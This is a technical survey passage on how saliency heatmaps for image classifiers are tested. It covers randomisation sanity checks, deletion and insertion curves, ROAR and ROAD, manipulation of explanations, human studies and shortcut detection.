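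The test has no fixed threshold for passing, and the measures can give conflicting results. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed about as high as the SSIM of the two methods that failed, so the conclusion that Grad-CAM passes is based on the other evidence.

The measures also gave conflicting results for integrated gradients and gradient times input. The bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks were randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

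The reason is that both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or its difference from the baseline. Take four pixels with values of 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8 and a baseline of zero:

| | Gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.3, −0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.54, 0.32 |
| Random network | 0.7, 0.2, −0.5, 0.3 | 0, 0, −0.45, 0.24 |

When the signs are ignored, both maps rank the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. With the signs included, it is −0.33. The two dark pixels stay at zero whatever the network computes. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the same effect preserves the digit's shape. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map whatever the weights are.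 Anyone using integrated gradients to examine a model should therefore display the signs.

### Training on shuffled labels

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, so a picture of a 7 may be labelled "2". A network can still memorise these labels, and Adebayo's team trained each network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its training images. On new images, it did no better than chance. The team then compared each network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

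The maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the values changed but the digit remained visible. A viewer could easily mistake these maps for sensible explanations, even though the network had learned no general relationship between digits and labels.

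Part of the resemblance to an edge detector comes from convolution itself. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3×3 filter with weights $w_{kl}$, then ReLU, and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i-k,\,j-l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In an area of uniform brightness, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so the ReLUs are all active or all inactive and every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge only some are active, and the gradient differs. This happens even with random weights.

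### The influence of the task and the network

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network's map may highlight the digit, as a correct map of a trained network should. Similarity between the two maps is therefore weak evidence about the method. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the test uses.

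They designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, some of the digits had a rectangle or an empty circle beside them. One network learned to name the added shape and a second to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. A third task paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.

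Guided backpropagation passed this modified test. Its maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In the pair of photographs, it highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients gave the same results. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

Their evidence consists of example pictures rather than similarity scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training. It does not show that the method responds to the final layers, because a network that does not need to detect baboons can learn to filter them out in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation would reflect that. The method can therefore pass this test and still explain poorly why one class scored higher than another, as Nie and colleagues' results suggest.

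The result also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to networks that find objects and draw boxes around them. They rated the change in the maps by eye on six criteria, using 15 detections. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both scored 7 on the detector EfficientDet-D0. On Faster R-CNN, an older detector, guided backpropagation scored 1 and integrated gradients scored 5. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to modify, so the method gives the plain gradient on that network.

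### Noise and structure that survives randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should depend on the weights but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One problem is the similarity measure. For patches $A$ and $B$ from two maps, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

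where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two patches of independent noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the whole factor almost zero. A program that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Plain gradient maps are grainy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

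The other problem is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map should give the lake little relevance both before and after randomisation. Binder's team found this pattern in LRP maps after randomising VGG-16 above its twelfth layer. In ResNet-34, randomising one convolution near the end barely changed the map. Most of the signal bypassed that convolution through the skip connection, and the logits before and after randomisation were clearly correlated.

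Strong activations also tend to remain influential after the weights are randomized. Suppose a unit has two equal-sized groups of inputs, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive under the random weights, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the second group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. A map can therefore keep highlighting the same regions because they still dominate the output.

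These arguments explain why a good method's maps may change slowly, but they do not fully explain the results for guided backpropagation. Its maps still looked the same at the end of Adebayo's cascade, when no trained layer was left. However, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients when Binder's team blurred the highest-ranked patches and measured the fall in the class probability. A map that recovers the image's distinctive content may do well in such a test without identifying the evidence for a particular class. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to decide whether the weights have any effect on a map.

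### Later versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revisions. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages the maps from about 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. The aim is to keep noise from being mistaken for sensitivity. Under this test, the SSIM scores of plain gradients and SmoothGrad rose strongly, meaning that their maps changed less than the original test suggested. The largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, so much of the difference remained.

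Efficient MPRT does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random network. The test assumes that a faithful map becomes more disordered when the network is randomized. It ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, reversing the original result. But a histogram does not record position, so $q$ would be zero if the high values moved from a dog to the grass and the overall distribution of values stayed the same.

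Every method's maps changed to some degree under randomisation, so Hedström's team considers all the methods to pass the yes-or-no version. The rankings varied with the network and dataset, and in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP's ε-rule ranked below an attribution made of random numbers. The team also scored the tests themselves for reliability, with 1 being perfect. The revised versions usually scored higher than the original, but no version scored above 0.74 in any setting.

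Recent papers still use the randomisation test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls it a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) deliberately omits SSIM. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, different measures gave conflicting results for one type of map. Its cosine similarity to the original map was 0.963 after full randomisation, which would suggest a clear failure, but the patch rankings before and after were negatively correlated, and the hottest 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values can have high cosine similarity even when their hot spots differ, so one measure is not enough to judge whether a map fails the test.

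*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a test by Kindermans and colleagues in which the map should stay the same. The test adds a constant to every pixel and adjusts the biases of the first layer so that the network's output does not change. The review treats any change in the map as unwanted sensitivity. This seems too strict for integrated gradients unless the baseline shifts along with the image, because the map depends on the difference between the two.

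### Heat in an area the network cannot use

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. Grad-CAM, for example, passed them but still highlights areas that have no effect on the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed this with a VGG-16 they had altered so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels cannot influence the class scores. The network remained a usable classifier, and its first guess was right for 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

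The team chose 100 of ImageNet's animal classes at random for the test images. Each image in the first set joins the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. These images have a visible seam, so the team made a second set with the image generator DALL·E 3. They asked it for one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped the result so that one animal was mostly in the blocked area.

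The table shows how much of each map's heat lay in the blocked area, using the same root-of-squares measure as before. A uniform map would score 49%. Opti-CAM searches for the feature-map weights that give the masked image the highest class score.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
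| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Every method that gives each feature map a single weight highlighted the blocked area. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did so without using gradients, so the problem is the single weight rather than the gradient. Eigen-CAM did worst, as expected given that it ignores the classifier's final layers.

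HiResCAM scored zero because the gradient of every blocked cell is zero. But its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, while only the bottom 24% has no influence on the output. The filters spread information from the pixels in between to cells higher up in the grid, so HiResCAM can miss pixels that affect the output even though it is right about the cells.

The team's theorem about untrained networks with half their grid blocked gives a lower bound for the heat. With one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, max pooling, one linear layer and random weights of standard deviation $\tau$, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position satisfies

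$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y)\big] \ge \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\|p\|_2$$

where the feature maps measure $h \times w$ before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it, and $\|p\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch of image at that position. The bound depends on how bright the patch is and is the same whether or not the network can use it.

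### Small changes to the image

A map can also be unstable when the network stays the same. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added random noise to MNIST digits. The class probability barely changed, but the maps varied considerably, especially those made with LIME or by covering parts of the image.

Deliberate changes to an image have a larger effect. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs so slightly that people could not tell the difference. The predicted labels stayed the same, but the maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT could highlight entirely different parts of the picture. Ghorbani's team worries about medicine, where a doctor might use a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy.

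Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that they produced maps chosen in advance. A photograph of a dog, for example, produced the heatmap of a cat. The team tested six methods on VGG-16, including guided backpropagation and LRP, with 100 images per method. No classification changed, and the network's whole output typically moved by only about 0.001, so a user who checked the class probabilities would not notice the alteration.

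A function of two pixels shows how this is possible:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) the output is also 1, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the map highlights only the other pixel. Both gradients are correct. The instability comes from the function, so a method that measures sensitivity faithfully has to reproduce it.

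Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the curvature of the surface of equal outputs limits how much the gradient's direction can change. A ReLU network's surface has kinks, where the curvature is unlimited. As a defence, they compute the map with SoftPlus in place of ReLU, using a $\beta$ of about 1. In the example, this gives a gradient of about (0.50, 0.50) at both points. On the altered photographs, SoftPlus largely restored the original maps, as did SmoothGrad, which is slower. Both defences also made the smoothed maps harder, though not impossible, to manipulate directly. As with SmoothGrad in general, the map then describes a smoothed version of the network.

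### Changes to the network

Someone who controls the network can alter its maps without changing the images. According to Taimeskhanov's team, Heo and colleagues retrained networks to make Grad-CAM maps unreliable. This matters when a company uses heatmaps to convince a customer or regulator that its model ignores some feature of the image.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and a network's behaviour on them leaves its slope in other directions free. Suppose that two pixels are always equal in real images. Then these two functions make identical predictions on every real image:

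$$f = x_1 + x_2, \qquad g = 11x_1 - 9x_2$$

The gradients of $f$ and $g$ are (1, 1) and (11, −9) respectively, so a gradient map of $g$ shows the second pixel as evidence against the class. Smoothing would not change this, because the gradient of $g$ is the same everywhere. Covering one pixel at a time would also give different results for the two functions, because it makes the pixels differ. Changing both pixels together, as they change in real images, has the same effect on $f$ and $g$.

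## Measuring whether highlighted pixels matter to the score

A heatmap can change with the network's weights and still highlight pixels that barely affect the score. To measure the pixels' effect directly, researchers alter them in order of their heatmap values and record how the score changes. Different versions of this test measure slightly different things, and all of their results depend on what replaces the altered pixels.

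### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such measures alongside RISE, their random-mask method. The deletion test removes pixels a few at a time, starting with the hottest, and records the class probability after each step. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

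$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P_c(x_{-s})\,ds, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 P_c(x_{+s})\,ds$$

Here $x_{-s}$ is the image without its most salient fraction $s$ of pixels, and $x_{+s}$ is the starting image with only that fraction restored. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose an image has four patches and a class probability of 0.9. If removing the patches in one map's order gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the deletion score is about 0.23. If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is about 0.68, because that map ranks the important patches last.

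The two tests can disagree about the same map. In the earlier picture of two goldfish, one visible fish is enough to give the full goldfish probability. A map that ranks one fish first and the other last gets an excellent insertion score, because the first fish restores the probability at once. Its deletion score is poor, because the second fish keeps the probability high until the end. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. It argues for deletion, which starts from the actual photograph, while insertion starts from an image far from it.

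Details of the procedure also affect the scores. Petsiuk's team used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred starting image for insertion, and noted that the blurred start raises every method's insertion score. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) reports that some studies stop after a fixed share of the pixels, such as 3.6%, 30% or 50%. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. But RISE finds important pixels by covering parts of the image, so it has an advantage in a test that also covers parts of the image.

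### Average drop and increase in confidence

Average drop and increase in confidence come from the original evaluation of Grad-CAM++. They replace the curve with a single masked image, the photograph multiplied by its rescaled heatmap. If $p_i$ is the class probability for photograph $i$ and $o_i$ the probability for the masked version, then for $N$ photographs

$$\text{Average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\,p_i - o_i)}{p_i}, \qquad \text{Increase} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[o_i > p_i]$$

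If one photograph's score goes from 0.8 to 0.6 and another's from 0.5 to 0.7, the drops are 25% and 0%, since a rise counts as no drop. The average drop is 12.5%, and the increase in confidence is 50% because one of the two scores rose.

A low average drop means that the highlighted area is nearly enough for the prediction. However, the measure favours large maps. A map with a value of 1 everywhere explains nothing, but it gets a perfect average drop of zero because it leaves the photograph unchanged.

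Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, tested a small CNN that recognises the hand signs of the Bangla alphabet. When only the highlighted pixels were kept and the rest of the image was blacked out, the probability of the predicted sign fell by an average of 53.7% for Grad-CAM and 97.4% for Grad-CAM++, whose maps were tighter around the fingers. They conclude that the Grad-CAM++ maps leave out context that the network uses. This is plausible, but a photograph that is black except for a few fingers is also unlike anything in the training data, which could lower the probability on its own.

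### Rank agreement with occlusion

Another approach compares the heatmap with a sliding-patch (occlusion) map of the same image. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ positions is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a position's ranks in the two maps (this form assumes no ties). The result is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Selvaraju and colleagues reported 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

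Grad-CAM agreed better with occlusion, but both correlations were weak. This may be partly because most positions in a photograph hardly affect the score, so their ranking is mostly random. The occlusion map is also an imperfect reference, since it can miss evidence that appears in more than one place.

### Comparing the score with a random order

An insertion score of 0.9 means little without the score for a random order of pixels. Ahmed and Syfullah included this control, and so did *AgroVisNet*, the 2026 study of crop diseases, which shares two authors with the sign-language study. Both studies used Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 test images.

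| Study | Measure | The two methods | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 and 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Hand signs | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 and 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Crop diseases | Insertion | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Crop diseases | Deletion | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.225 |

The best insertion score is higher for the crops than for the hand signs, but it beats the random order by only 0.030, compared with 0.283 for the signs. One likely reason is that insertion started from a blurred image. The crop network still classified more than 90% of images correctly at the fourth of five blur levels, so it may have recognised many plants before the test restored much detail.

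The crop maps did worse than the random order on deletion. *AgroVisNet* explains that the leaf fills most of the frame and its disease symptoms are spread out, so removing one compact area leaves plenty of evidence. Deleting pixels in random order removes some of the evidence everywhere. The paper concludes that insertion and average drop, the measures on which its maps score well, are more informative for such images. A safer conclusion is that the highlighted areas help the network recognise the disease but are not necessary for it to do so.

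Established methods can also score below a random baseline. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports an insertion score of 0.233 for a random baseline on one network, compared with 0.194 for gradient times input and 0.154 for a sliding patch.

### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effect of lost evidence from that of an unnatural image with ROAR (remove and retrain). The procedure has four steps:

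1. Train a network and make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network's training images all contained average-coloured pixels, so these pixels should no longer disrupt its predictions. If its accuracy is low, the removed pixels presumably contained information that the remaining ones lack. Hooker's team trained ResNet-50 five times for each setting, using three collections of photographs.

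After the team replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy was 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact ones. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unfamiliar.

The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining. A lower figure is better for the method.

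| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from plain gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, from plain gradients | 10.41% |

All three basic methods did worse than random. The same was generally true on the other datasets and at other levels of pixel removal, although guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad generally didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, both did far better than random. The study did not include Grad-CAM.

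The basic methods did poorly partly because the team ranked pixels by signed values, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient counted as one of the least important. Simonyan's saliency map uses absolute values, which put pixels in the same order as squared values. With squared values, the basic methods did slightly better than random. That is still a poor result, but the finding is weaker than its usual summary suggests.

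### Information in the shape of the mask

Retraining creates its own problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object. When the object is removed, a retrained network can still infer its side from the position of the blank area, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

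They describe the effect with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $x'$ is the altered image, $M$ the mask and $C$ the class, then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third subtracts the part of that information that the altered image does not reveal. If all removed pixels have the same colour, a network can easily recognise the mask, so the third term is close to zero and the left side includes nearly all the information in the mask's shape.

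Rong's team measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network that received only the masks, and no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. A random mask contains no information about the class, which may help explain why random rankings beat the basic methods in ROAR.

### ROAD: a less visible fill

Rong's team proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which makes the mask harder to recognise. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

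$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Some neighbours are usually missing too, so the method solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the averaging.

To see whether the new fill made the test more consistent, the team ranked eight methods, all based on integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. For example, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients was the best of four variants in one ranking and the worst in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

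The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 with a fixed-colour fill. ROAD therefore skips retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR on the same hardware.

This consistency does not prove the rankings are right, because two tests can share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias by blurring heatmaps before testing them. Blurring uses neither the network nor the photograph, so it cannot add information about how the network decides. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

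The likely reason is that a blurred map removes connected areas, while a grainy one removes scattered pixels that a network can infer from their neighbours. Song's team showed this on photographs of birds with two random controls, which chose the pixels to remove without using the classifier. With 90% of the image removed, retrained networks reached 61.95% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered but only 5.33% if they formed a single rectangle.

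Hooker's team noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so their mask shapes may explain part of their success. A fair control should have a shape similar to the heatmap's, such as random rectangles for a map with one compact hot area. Scattered random pixels are too easy to beat in some tests and, as the crop study shows, too hard in others.

### How the fill and the class change the result

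In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined these choices in a case study of a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches in order of importance and compared several fills. The "black" and "white" fills used values outside the range of the real scans. They also tested attention masking, which uses no fill and excludes the patch from the network's attention calculations, so no other patch can draw information from it.

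The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout follows the attention between patches through the layers and weights it by the gradients of the class score.

| Method | Black | Scan's minimum value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
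| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All three methods clearly beat the random order with attention masking, but with the black fill they could appear useless. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the failure of the fixed fills to the unnatural images they create. They also stress that the best method changes with the fill, but this matters less than the change relative to random, because the confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap in every column.

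Some transformer methods produce one map for all classes, while Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each. To compare the two types fairly, the team averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst of the eight class-independent versions. HiResCAM's score barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from information about the class.

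Poolpol and colleagues name two further influences that they did not vary: the size of the patches, and whether the curve plots the probability of the predicted class or the true one. The choice of class could matter a lot here, since the network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. For a wrongly classified scan, the probability of the true class may be low before the test removes anything.

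### Matching the method to the network

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, from May 2026, argues that an explanation method should fit the way a network computes its score. Grad-CAM suits networks that keep a spatial grid until the end, such as CNNs and the Swin transformer. Attention rollout, which doesn't use gradients, suits transformers that classify from a class token. The study tested this on 64×64-pixel maps of defects on silicon wafers.

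| Network and method | Deletion, filled with zeros | Random order, zeros | RISE, zeros | Deletion, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

Attention rollout did much better than Grad-CAM when zeros replaced the pixels. The choice of method explains at least part of the difference, because Grad-CAM on the same ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, about the same as replacing pixels in a random order.

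Matching the method to the network does not guarantee a good map. Grad-CAM was supposed to suit the two CNNs but did no better than random on either. Its maps for ResNet18 highlighted nearly the same corner of the wafer whatever the defect. RISE beat the matched method on every network, but it needed 4,000 forward passes per image. With a blurred fill, attention rollout lost its advantage, and ResNet18 with Grad-CAM had the best score.

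A second dataset, photographs of manufactured objects, gave different results again. Grad-CAM beat RISE on both CNNs and on Swin, while RISE beat attention rollout on ViT-Tiny. The paper therefore treats faithfulness as a property of the network, method and fill together. Anyone using heatmaps for inspection has to test the exact combination on their own images, with a fill that suits those images, because a zero means "no wafer here" on a wafer map but is a black pixel in a photograph.

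### Why finding the object is a different test

The pointing game and intersection over union (IoU) both compare the heatmap with an area that a person has marked. If $H$ is the part of the map above some threshold and $G$ is the marked area, then

$$\text{Pointing accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap G|}{|H \cup G|}$$

A high pointing game score or IoU shows that the map finds the object. The pointing game uses only the map's highest-valued pixel, and a map that always peaked in the centre would score many hits because photographers tend to centre their subject. IoU depends on the threshold and gives a low score to a map that marks only part of an object, even if that is the only part the network uses.

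Neither measure uses the network's output. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road beneath it. A faithful map would highlight the road, which both measures would count as an error. A method that always highlighted the car would score well without revealing that the classifier might fail on a car parked on grass.

On photographs of manufactured objects, attention rollout on ViT-Tiny had the highest overlap with the real defects (IoU 0.244) but the worst deletion score of the four matched methods (0.770). ResNet18 with Grad-CAM had the best deletion score (0.413) but an IoU of only 0.133. Localisation is a fair test of a heatmap only if separate evidence shows that the network relies on the marked object.

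### Tests with planted evidence

One way to get such evidence is to build the data so that the right answer is known. Yona and Greenfeld did this by adding shapes to digits, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues by cutting part of the image off from the output. Hooker and colleagues used a simpler, artificial dataset to check ROAR itself. Each example has 16 values, and its label is whether $z$ is positive:

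$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The vector $a$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only the first four values contain $z$. The disturbance $\eta$ affects the values through $d$, and $\epsilon$ is additional noise. Hooker's team then tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 values without $z$ at the top. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed these values, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they removed the first of the four informative values.

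Hooker's team regards this as proof that retraining is necessary. But the test without retraining correctly showed that the original model depends on the other 12 values, which it can use to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the first four. A retrained model can manage without those 12 because the first four are enough to separate $z$ from $\eta$. ROAR therefore measures which inputs contain information about the label that the others lack, while a heatmap is supposed to show which inputs one particular model uses.

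The same difference affects any test that plants a clue in the training images. Even if the clue is reliable, the network may not learn to use it, especially if the object itself is just as informative. The experimenter has to change only the clue and confirm that the score changes before concluding that a heatmap is wrong to leave it out.

### Running the tests with Quantus

Hedström and colleagues released Quantus, a toolkit for testing explanations, in 2022. Rong and colleagues mention that it includes an official implementation of ROAD. Using shared code avoids accidental differences between studies, such as two versions of the same fill. The user still has to choose the fill, the step size and the class, and should report these choices along with the score for a random order.

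## What people learn from the maps

People can learn nothing from a heatmap even when it highlights exactly the pixels that matter to the score, so finding out what they learn takes experiments with people. The researchers who developed the methods ran the first experiments and got encouraging results, but larger experiments later gave mixed or negative results.

### Recognising the class and the better network

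Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on 43 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They chose photographs with objects of exactly two classes, made a map for each class, and asked the workers which class a map depicted. Workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the coarser Grad-CAM map. Adding Grad-CAM to deconvolution maps raised the figure from 53.33% to 61.23%. Guessing would be right half the time, so workers were only 11 points above chance even with the better maps.

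In another experiment, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, which is less accurate. The team used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, showed one map from each network, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, the average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Workers could therefore pick the better network without seeing either make a mistake. But guided backpropagation mostly recovers the image, and its score was nearly as high, so workers may have just preferred the network with the cleaner-looking maps.

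### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

Selvaraju's team also used Grad-CAM to find gender bias in a classifier. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy in a later test. Its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. It then reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

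The improvement supports the diagnosis. But a list of the misclassified pictures would have revealed the same fault, so this case does not prove that the maps were necessary.

Researchers call a classifier that relies on such a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made LRP maps for a classifier trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's tag. In some horse pictures, the heat lay mostly on the tag. Cutting the tag out weakened the "horse" score considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".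 According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the contest's organisers and participants had overlooked the tags for many years.

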